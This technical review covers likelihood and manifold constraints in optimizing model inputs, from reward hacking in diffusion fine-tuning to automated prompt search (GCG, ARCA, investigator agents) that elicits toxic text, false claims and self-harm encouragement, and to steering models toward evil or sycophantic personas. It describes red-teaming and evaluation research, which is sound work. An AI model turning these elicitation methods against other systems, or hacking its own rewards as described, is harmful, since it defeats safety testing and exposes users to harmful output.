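The main comparison between MIRA and Direct Noise Optimization used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts, each naming an animal. Both methods ran for 50 optimization steps, and Direct Noise Optimization used its own noise penalty. When the images were optimized for the aesthetic score, 100 volunteers comparing pairs preferred MIRA's 80.30% of the time, with ties counted as half. The preference rate for MIRA was only 55.75% on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with HPSv2 as the reward.

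The table gives the average rewards on the animal prompts. It also shows how often GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, preferred each method's image to one from the unmodified generator.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Preferred | Brightness | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 5.37 | – | −0.12 | – |
| Best of 50 random images | 6.11 | 56% | 0.11 | 76% |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.04 | 42% | 0.95 | 76% |
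| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 0.81 | 91% |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, about 8% of the gain from Direct Noise Optimization. Picking the best of 50 random images raised it more than twice as much as MIRA did, in a third of the time. The 80.30% win rate therefore comes from comparing slightly changed images with heavily optimized ones. It is good evidence that the heavily optimized images are unattractive, since GPT-4o also ranked them below the unmodified images. It does not show that MIRA's penalty works better than stopping Direct Noise Optimization early. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same aesthetic score.

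The brightness results support MIRA more strongly. It achieved 87% of the older method's gain, and GPT-4o preferred its images in 78% of direct comparisons. The darkness results are similar, with 84% of the gain and a 64% win rate. In one case, the older method produced an almost completely black picture when asked for a white cat. However, GPT-4o was instructed to penalise oversaturated, oversharpened and nearly monochrome images, which favours MIRA somewhat.

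A separate measure of drift supports these judgments. Zhai and colleagues compared the optimized images with 900 ordinary ones using CMMD, a distance between two collections of images. The distance was 0.281 for Direct Noise Optimization and 0.063 for MIRA. This is convincing evidence that MIRA stays closer to the generator's normal output, but part of the difference must come from MIRA changing the images less.

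### KL penalties in fine-tuning

Noise optimization changes one image at a time, whereas fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, often with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's output distribution. Fine-tuning experiments with this penalty should therefore show whether it solves reward hacking.

He and colleagues compared training runs of equal length with and without such a penalty. One reward measured how legible the text in the image was. The other, GenEval, checks whether an image has the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. They did not use HPSv3, a model of human preferences, in training.

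| Training | Trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 for text, 0.63 for GenEval | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

The penalty preserved quality and diversity but also reduced the reward that training was meant to raise. These runs can't show whether the penalty prevented reward hacking or only delayed it.

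Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels and found the same kinds of reward hacking in both. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the hacking takes to appear. Models trained only on GenEval tended to draw the requested objects with missing or simplified backgrounds. Adding HPSv2 as a second reward gave richer scenes, but the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training. Liang and colleagues therefore still recommend stopping training early.

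*Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty, but the penalized model scored higher on all five measures of image quality and human preference. The result was similar for text, where the penalty reduced the trained reward only from 0.93 to 0.92. When the reward was PickScore, the penalty made little difference to quality but prevented a loss of diversity.

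In theory, a KL penalty should do more than slow training down. Once training has converged, the penalized model is closer to the original than any other model with the same average reward. But it may still hack the reward if only bad images earn a reward that high. The two studies also differ in their training methods, and Liang and colleagues judged the hacking by eye. *Flow-GRPO*'s measurements are the stronger evidence on whether a well-tuned penalty can improve images at the same reward, but they do not rule out the delayed hacking that Liang and colleagues saw.

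### Searching for the generator's own failures

In all these methods, a distorted picture is an unwanted by-product. But for a researcher testing the generator, a distorted or irrelevant picture may be the failure they are looking for. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, a system for finding such failures. It searches over both text and noise, but only the noise search tests the latent space.

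SAGE begins with a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and a random noise vector. It searches for a change to the noise, of at most 1 in each coordinate, that makes a group of image classifiers stop detecting the cat. The gradient nearly vanishes passing back through the many denoising steps, so during the search SAGE also mixes a small amount of the change directly into a partly denoised image near the end of the process. It removes this shortcut before generating the final picture, so the shortcut cannot cause the failure.

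The search may still find a correct image that the classifiers mislabel, such as a normal cat in an unusual style, instead of a real generator failure. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects. In a small test, people confirmed 77.5% of the reported failures with this classifier, up from 32.5% without it.

In the main experiment, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 20 common objects, every search succeeded according to the classifiers, and human raters confirmed 80.7% of them. A standard gradient attack without the shortcut succeeded in 64.3% of searches according to the classifiers, but only 12.5% according to the raters.

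Some of the confirmed failures were images distorted beyond recognition, and the same noise often produced similar distortions with other prompts. Others looked natural but left out the requested object and showed only its usual background.

#### Whether the noise was a freak draw

A bad image produced from extremely unlikely noise would be an artifact of the search, because no ordinary user would start from that noise. Liu and colleagues therefore applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a bell curve, and rejected any vector with a p-value below 0.05. They also set thresholds of 0.05 for the mean and 1.05 for the variance. By these standards, 12.7% of SAGE's successful noise vectors were outliers, compared with 75.0% for the standard attack.

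The difference between the methods is large, but the checks are fairly weak. With 16,384 coordinates, the mean of a random draw has a standard deviation of about 0.008, and the variance has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The threshold for the mean is therefore more than six standard deviations from its expected value, and the threshold for the variance is more than four. All three checks also depend only on the coordinates' values and not on their arrangement, so the sorted ramp would pass whenever the original random draw did.

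Liu and colleagues next examined the space around the noise vectors that gave distorted images. They widened the allowed range of each coordinate until the distortion disappeared or the noise became an outlier. Each failure lay in a connected region where every sample gave a similar distorted image. They inferred that random sampling would reach such regions with meaningful probability.

That inference is too strong, because a region with non-zero probability can still be too improbable to matter. A region that covers 90% of the probability in each of 16,384 coordinates has a total probability of 0.9^16,384, or about e^(−1,726). The connected regions do show that the failures are stable under small changes to the noise. Liu and colleagues also say that random sampling can produce the distorted images, but they do not report how often.

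They directly measured how often images had missing objects. They ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and noted how quickly it found a failure for each. They then chose five common classes from among the most fragile: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. For each, they generated 5,000 random images and counted those that did not match the prompt.

| Generator | Searches that succeeded | Relative size of failure region | Failures among random images |
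|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.0% | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.5% | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE, an early text-to-image model | 96.5% | 0.060 | 50.5% |

These failures also occur with ordinary random noise, so they are not artifacts of the search. The generators that failed most often in random sampling were also the easiest to attack, although three models are too few to establish a general rule. The rates apply only to classes that Liu and colleagues chose because they were fragile, so the average rate over all classes is probably lower.

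## Prompts optimized under a language model's likelihood

A prompt for a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Unlike an image generator's starting noise, it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, there is no token halfway between "dog" and "canine". With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts, and almost all of them are gibberish.

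Gradients can still guide the search. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers, the embedding. If g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding e at some position, then swapping in a token with embedding e′ should change the objective by roughly

(e′ − e) · g.

One gradient calculation ranks every possible token swap at every position. The ranking is rough because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. The program then computes the exact likelihood for only some of the most promising swaps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which several later methods build on, repeats these steps many times.

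Without further limits, prompt optimization returns gibberish, much as activation maximization in images returns static. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, give the same explanation, that fluent language is a small manifold in the space of prompts and the objective does not favour it. The usual remedy is a likelihood penalty, which is easier to apply to text than to images because a language model computes the probability of any text directly.

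### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the log-likelihood of a prompt x with n tokens is a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The sum falls as a prompt gets longer, so researchers usually divide it by n. The negative of this average is the cross-entropy H, and perplexity is e^H. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so H is 9.21 / 4 = 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been drawn from ten equally likely tokens. If the last token's probability were one in a million instead, the perplexity would be 100.

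Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of random 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large text dataset, and found an average of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and a cross-entropy one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 121. They regard prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of real text.

A prompt's perplexity can also fall below that range. Repeating one word soon makes a prompt highly predictable, so its perplexity can be far below that of ordinary prose. Rewarding low perplexity without limit can therefore favor repetitive prompts, just as rewarding high image density produced blank pictures.

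### Searching for a prompt and its output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. The user writes an auditing objective φ(x, o) that describes the unwanted behaviour. To find prompts that make a model switch languages, for example, φ is high when x is French and o is English. The pair counts only if o is the model's greedy completion of x, meaning the text it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. This condition has no gradient, so their algorithm, ARCA, maximizes

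φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

If p(o | x) is above one half, o must be the greedy completion, because every token in it then has a probability above one half.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. For an output token, it computes the exact probability of every candidate given the preceding text in one run of the model. It estimates each candidate's effect on the rest of the objective from gradients averaged over several random tokens, then scores the best candidates exactly. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses only a gradient estimate, which ignores how probable an output token is given the preceding text. ARCA reliably found harmless prompts with toxic completions that weren't specified in advance, while AutoPrompt never did.

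In another test, the search had to find prompts that a model completes with the name of a given US senator. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. Many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words, so Jones and colleagues also ran the test with lowercase tokens only. ARCA's success rate fell to 55% and AutoPrompt's to 30%. On GPT-J, which has about eight times as many parameters, the same restriction lowered ARCA's rate from 58% to 41%.

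To get more natural prompts, ARCA adds the average log-likelihood of the prompt's tokens to its objective φ, with a weight between 0 and 1, and can also hold the opening words fixed. Some of the prompts it found are readable and expose plausible errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. It also completed "Russia USPS chairman" with Ed Markey, but that phrase has no correct completion, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-2 gets wrong in normal use.

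A fluent prompt does not help if the objective is faulty. When Jones and colleagues measured toxicity with a neural classifier, the search found text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. They replaced the classifier with a fixed toxicity score for each token, which is harder to exploit but cannot recognize an insult made of individually harmless words.

### Tracing the trade-off between activation and fluency

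Thompson and colleagues use a likelihood penalty to find out what excites a neuron or another internal feature of a language model. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

f(x) − λ · H(x),

where f is the feature's activation and H is the prompt's cross-entropy. The best λ varies between features, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In every round, it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt, with one token changed in each copy. It then picks the best candidate for each λ from the whole pool. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, because the search otherwise gets stuck. The user receives a range of prompts and can choose how much fluency to give up.

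In one test on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the goal was to make "dog" the most likely next token without using the word in the prompt. The table gives the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for the highest-scoring other token, so a positive value means success.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | −1.58 |
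| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 0.97 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 3.24 |
| Word fragments and punctuation | 18,840 | 4.62 |

Most of the gain comes before the text becomes incoherent. Raising the perplexity from 91 to 208 adds 2.27 to the lead, while raising it another ninetyfold adds only 1.38. The second prompt is already strange, even though its perplexity is within one standard deviation of the average for real text. That comparison is lenient because the real text consists of random 12-token extracts, which usually start mid-sentence and are therefore harder to predict.

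EPO also found patterns that a search through real text could easily miss. One neuron responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the misspelling "exmaple", and to odd combinations of such phrases. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is ordinary for real text, EPO's prompts activated this neuron more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But results varied widely, with the highest activation in each run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs on the same neuron.

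EPO did less well in a broader test. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the model's internal activations at each of seven layers, and looked for prompts that pushed the activations along them. Without a fluency limit, EPO beat the best matches from 100 million tokens of real text. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the real text did slightly better, so EPO's advantage for these directions came from prompts unlike real text. EPO may still take less compute for studying a single feature, since each run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

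### What the fluency penalty costs

A penalty cannot raise the maximum of the original objective. At best it helps an imperfect search get closer to that maximum, and two studies suggest that it usually doesn't.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tried to replace an ordinary prompt with a different one that has the same effect. They generated 100 responses to the original prompt x* and used GCG to find the prompt x that makes those responses most probable. This approximately minimizes the divergence

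KL = E[log p(d | x*) − log p(d | x)],

where d is a response to the original prompt. The results were often garbled but worked surprisingly well. For "Describe the star formation process", the divergence was 4.4 for a string of fragments and 16.3 for a fluent question that GPT-4 had reconstructed from the responses.

They then added a fluency penalty. The printed loss function has the wrong sign, so minimizing it would favour improbable prompts, but this must be a typo because the penalty did make the prompts more fluent. Over 100 original prompts, the search without the penalty came closer to the original's effect in 70% of comparisons. The penalized search still beat GPT-4's suggestions in 81%, so the penalty worsened the results moderately.

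Replacing one of the odd tokens in a garbled prompt with a placeholder generally changed the model's responses more than replacing a token in the original prompt did, so the odd tokens are not just padding. Many garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Google's Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Quirks of one model therefore cannot fully explain why these prompts work. But the prompts are still far from anything a person would write, and are weak evidence about how the models handle ordinary requests.

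Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units tend to match single concepts better than neurons do. They chose 50 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and included more difficult ones than a random sample would contain. They ran GCG with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and heavier penalties lowered activations across the whole set. This counts against the idea that fluency makes the search easier, at least for hard features and a penalty that applies from the start.

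The penalty did not make the prompts easier to interpret either. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern behind each feature. GCG's prompts were rated about as clear with a penalty weight of 1 as with no penalty. Without a penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.645). There was no such correlation in Nguyen and colleagues' work on images. The difference may be because many of these text features respond to particular words, which remain recognizable even when the rest of the prompt is gibberish.

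### Drawing candidates from the language model

ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, relies less on the penalty and more on the source of its candidates. It starts with single tokens and extends them by adding tokens that are likely under the language model, either at the end or in the middle. After each extension, it keeps the candidates with the highest activations. It then refines the best prompts over 25 rounds, each time choosing randomly between GCG swaps and swaps drawn from the language model's predictions. It runs three separate groups of prompts in parallel so that variations on one early success don't replace all the other candidates.

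ADAPT does include a fluency penalty, but its weight at round t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s · (t − t_mid))),

which is small at first and rises around round t_mid. With λ_max = 3, as in their tests, and s = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 ten rounds before t_mid and 2.98 ten rounds after it. The search can therefore find the right pattern before fluency matters much.

In tests on 486 features from six layers, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, higher than EPO on 78.6%, and higher than BEAST, a search that only adds likely tokens at the end, on 84.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO because part of its search is for fluent prompts that score lower by design. The raters also found ADAPT's prompts significantly clearer than GCG's, with or without the penalty.

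In a separate test, GCG did better from a prompt written by a language model than from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. This is only modest evidence for starting from likely text, because each start was a single prompt. Using the language model to propose candidates is similar to searching over an image generator's codes, because both make realistic candidates more common without lowering the score of unrealistic ones.

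### Investigator agents

All of these methods run a new search for every target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train a second language model, the investigator, to write a suitable prompt x for any target response y. Its training objective has three terms:

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · (entropy of the investigator's prompts) + β₂ · E[log p(x)].

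The first term rewards prompts that produce the response, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to

p(x) · p(y | x),

which by Bayes' rule is how often that prompt would lie behind the response if prompts followed the language model's own distribution.

For example, suppose a natural opening has probability 10⁻¹² and leads to the response 1% of the time, while an instruction to repeat the response has probability 10⁻¹⁵ and produces it 90% of the time. Maximizing p(y | x) alone selects the instruction, but the ideal investigator writes the natural opening about 11 times as often as the instruction.

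In their main test, however, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The ideal distribution is then proportional to p(x)^(1/6) · p(y | x)^(5/3), which makes the instruction about 570 times as likely as the natural opening. Bayes' rule weights effectiveness and fluency equally, but these settings give effectiveness ten times as much weight as fluency, so the result is not the distribution of prompts that would naturally lead to the response.

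Li and colleagues first had Llama-3.1 8B continue a million passages of web text, then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. This stage alone approximates the distribution of real passages that precede a given continuation. They then trained the investigator to prefer whichever of two prompts makes the response more likely, which often led it to write mostly "repeat after me" prompts. Further rounds penalized the prompts that earlier rounds favoured, so the investigator had to find new strategies. The final version combines all the rounds.

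| Investigator | Average score | Best of 25 | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After preference training | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The scores are log-probabilities of the target response, so higher is better. Varying the prompts lowers the average score but raises the best one, which matters more when a tester can try 25 prompts.

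Li and colleagues also tried to elicit 3,600 false statements taken from common misconceptions. The combined investigator elicited 85.2% of them within 25 attempts. The first stage alone, which is the closest to natural text, elicited 81.7%, so the later training added little.

Only some of these are clear errors. In one case, the investigator asked an ordinary question about which visual cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama falsely answered that the cape's colour makes the animal charge. In another, the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of a vampire bite, and Llama described the transformation into a vampire. This counted as the false belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but continuing an obvious piece of fiction is a reasonable response. The same Llama model also judged the answers, which makes the success rate less reliable.

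### A lower bound on rare behaviour

Rare behaviours are hard to search for by sampling. If a prompt produces a behaviour in one of every 10,000 responses, a sample of 100 responses will contain no example 99% of the time. The prompt then looks no better than one that never produces the behaviour.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab where several of Li's co-authors work, addresses this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's employer page, *3b1b Talent*, the paper's propensity bound is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used the bound to train investigators that write realistic prompts.

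A standard way to build such a bound uses a helper q that readily produces the behaviour. If r(y) measures from 0 to 1 how well a response y meets the criterion, then

log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y)],

where E_p averages over the tested model's responses and E_q over the helper's. Suppose the helper writes one of two responses with equal probability, both of which fully meet the criterion, and the tested model gives them probabilities of 0.00006 and 0.00002. The ratios p/q are 0.00012 and 0.00004, and averaging their logarithms gives a bound of about 0.00007. The true rate is at least 0.00008. The search can now raise the bound step by step, even if the tested model never shows the behaviour in an ordinary sample.

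Transluce tested models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Such a response is a serious failure however rare it is. The bound depends on r, though, and a faulty judge can inflate it.

Transluce's later work shows how much the judge matters. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each triggered by a single prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited this. People therefore reviewed the results over several rounds, and a language model revised the criteria until the judge's verdicts consistently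 matched theirs. Chowdhury and colleagues then measured directly how often each behaviour occurred by generating many responses. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time.

### Fluent prompts that nobody sends

These rates describe what a model does after it receives the prompt. How often users see the failure also depends on how often they send such a prompt, which perplexity predicts poorly. A language model trained on web text gives high probability to sentences from news articles and manuals, though few people type these into a chatbot, and it may give lower probability to the hurried, misspelled questions that many users send.

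Exact wording is also far too specific. A 20-token question with a perplexity of 20, lower than that of most text in the Pile extracts, has a probability of 20⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. It is very unlikely to appear twice in a billion conversations, yet many people may ask the same thing in other words. Anthropic makes a similar objection to optimized prompts and instead searches for categories of queries, each described in a sentence and covering many prompts. A failure that occurs throughout a category is much more likely to affect users than one that disappears when a word changes.

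Estimating how many users a failure will affect requires a sample of queries like the ones users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, then uses the largest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over many more queries. If one query in a million triggers a failure, a test with 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including such a query, but a service that handles a billion will receive about 1,000 of them. Adding optimized prompts to the sample would make the failure look far more common than it is.

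## Steering a language model's internal activations

A search over prompts can only reach internal states that some text produces. Activation steering edits the states directly. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and between two layers it holds a list of numbers for that token, called its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. To steer the model, a program replaces the activation h at one layer with

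h + c · v,

where v is a direction associated with a trait and the coefficient c sets the strength. The later layers then continue from the altered activation.

The simplest way to find v is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. Researchers use steering to control a model's style or persona, and to check whether a direction represents what they think it does.

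### Why strong steering breaks the text

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of Llama 3.1 8B steered hard towards positive sentiment. After the opening "as a young child," the model wrote "I was a very good student" three times in a row. When the text said that a government had announced plans, it continued with plans to build a new 1,000,000,000,000 and kept adding zeros.

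Luo and colleagues found that the added steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation, whose average length was 11.6. If the two are perpendicular, adding a vector of equal length produces an activation of length 16.4, and one twice as long produces 25.9. The common explanation for the broken text is that such activations lie off the activation manifold, the region where activations fall when the model reads ordinary text. The later layers learned to process only activations in that region.

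Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this explanation into a formula. For each question they take two prepared answers, one with the trait and one without. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them. As the coefficient grows, preference first rises in a nearly straight line and then flattens, while utility peaks near zero and falls on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a validity factor,

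D(c) = (1 + (c − c₀)² / L)^(−p),

where c₀ is the coefficient at which the activation is back on the manifold, and L and p determine how fast validity decays with distance from there. Utility is proportional to D(c), plus a constant. Preference also contains the product c · D(c), because the push towards the trait only works as far as the later layers can still read the activation.

For example, with c₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = ½, coefficients of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give D values of 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24, and c · D values of 0.89, 1.41, 1.79 and 1.94. The push towards the trait levels off just below 2 while validity keeps falling, so beyond a certain point stronger steering only damages the text.

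The formula explained more than 95% of the variance in most tests on two models. This is limited evidence for the manifold because the formula has eight adjustable numbers for each utility curve, with separate settings for positive and negative coefficients, and many other smooth curves with one peak would fit about as well. Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists and do not measure any activation's distance from it. Their utility score also falls if the model gives a good answer in different words.

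Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far edited activations were from ordinary ones for three common kinds of edit, including adding a difference of averages. In each case, the edited activations differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary activations differ among themselves. But leaving the manifold is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv is zero, then adding v to the activation doesn't change that layer's result. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about edits that activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that do nothing on ordinary inputs. The weight of 5 in the two-dimensional example at the start was a simple hidden pathway, since it had no effect as long as y was zero.

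### Adding noise and denoising

Luo and colleagues' remedy is the Generative Latent Prior, or GLP, a diffusion model that generates activations instead of images. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. For the 8B model, GLP has 3.4 billion parameters. It corrects a steered activation in five steps, adapted from a method for making edited pictures look realistic:

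1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each coordinate so that ordinary activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Mix the result with Gaussian noise, half and half. This is a noise level of 0.5.
4. Remove the noise with GLP in 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation on to the next layer.

A higher noise level lets GLP correct more, but it also erases more of the original activation and the trait.

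For Gaussian data and a perfect denoiser, it is possible to calculate how much of the steering survives. Along a direction in which ordinary activations have standard deviation σ, the procedure on average keeps a fraction

σ / √(σ² + 1)

of any shift. That is 95% for σ = 3, 71% for σ = 1 and 10% for σ = 0.1. Shifts in directions where real activations vary widely mostly survive, and shifts in directions where they hardly vary mostly disappear. This resembles projection onto the manifold, but it is only partial. Where σ = 1, a shift of six standard deviations still leaves one of 4.2. Real activations are not Gaussian, and GLP can learn curved shapes, so the true fractions will differ.

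The calculation also suggests that GLP could weaken a trait along with the artifacts if the trait rarely appears in web text, because such a trait may add little to the variation in the training activations. Likelihood penalties have the same problem with rare failures.

### How realistic the generated activations are

People can't judge a generated activation by looking at it, as they can an image, so Luo and colleagues relied on statistics. They generated 50,000 activations from pure noise and compared them with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the averages and covariances of two sets differ. For comparison, they used a sparse autoencoder, which had the easier task of reconstructing real activations.

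| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP (largest version for each model) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP is much closer to the real activations on the small model and somewhat closer on the large one. Luo and colleagues call its samples nearly indistinguishable from real activations, partly because they overlap in a plot of the two directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder's reconstructions also overlap with real activations in such a plot, so this test is easy to pass.

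A second test checked whether the later layers can still use the denoised activations. Luo and colleagues took ordinary text, added noise to every token's activation, denoised it with GLP, and ran the rest of Llama 3.1 8B on the result. The model's average loss per token rose by 0.0513 (about 5% in perplexity), compared with 0.1976 (about 22%) for the sparse autoencoder. This is good evidence that GLP preserves most of what the later layers need, although the test used only unsteered activations.

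### Steering with the prior

The main steering test used 500 directions chosen at random from a sparse autoencoder, each with a written description of the text that activates it. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along each direction at ten strengths. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the description. With GLP, the outputs matched the descriptions better at the same fluency. Some directions that seemed mislabeled had therefore failed at least partly because steering moved the activations off the manifold.

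The improved text can still be poor. One direction's description was "specific proper nouns and significant dates", and the prompt asked the model to solve a cubic equation. The model listed multiple-choice answers without GLP, and with GLP it made up a history of the equation with dates, which fits the description but does not solve the equation. Average fluency at this example's settings was only 0.56 without GLP and 0.65 with it.

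The persona tests steered the chat version of the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, with 200 answers per persona. GLP again produced more of the trait at the same fluency, although it was trained on activations from the version without chat training. At a fluency of 34 out of 100, the steering coefficient was 2 without GLP and 3 with it. GLP may cancel part of each push, which would explain the difference. Answers at that fluency were menacing but rambling, with or without GLP.

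Larger priors work better. Luo and colleagues trained versions of GLP with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and the training loss followed

0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the amount of computation. Every 60-fold increase in C halves the gap to 0.52. Steering towards positive sentiment improved in step with the loss. Luo and colleagues measured this only for steering vectors at least as long as the average activation, where GLP helps most, so the trend says little about gentle steering.

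GLP receives no information about the intended trait. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar model that also takes a written description, such as "Be helpful". It runs a real activation partway back towards noise under one description and regenerates it under another. This produced the strongest personas on all three models tested, counting only answers above a minimum level of coherence. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less compute. It keeps the activation's length fixed and penalizes changes most in the directions that real activations use most. This limits side effects but does not keep the activation on the manifold.

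### Following a curve through activation space

For some concepts, the shape of the manifold is simple enough to fit directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the model's activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one for each day, lie in order around a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them and steered the model by moving its activation along the curve.

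A straight line between two days cuts across the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day of the week. Along straight lines, the model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Along the loop, the answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

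To measure how natural the answers were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. At each point of a steering path, they computed the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

between the steered probabilities p and the nearest probabilities q on that curve. The table gives the average distance along the path, where lower is more natural.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
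|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The improvement averages a factor of 2.8. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output probabilities follow their natural curve, and the resulting paths bent in roughly the same way as the activation manifold. This is convincing evidence that the curve matters to the model's computation. But both kinds of path start and end at the same averages, so the experiment compares only the states in between and does not test what happens when a large coefficient pushes an activation far past its target, as in the sentiment examples.

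The curve also requires labelled answers and a known order, such as a cycle for weekdays. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by training an encoder so that the distance between two activations' codes matches the distance between the output probabilities the activations lead to. The user still supplies the concept words, such as the seven days. The resulting paths were more natural than those of earlier methods by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months, but less natural on letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a learned approximation is useful, and explicitly not that a smooth manifold exists.

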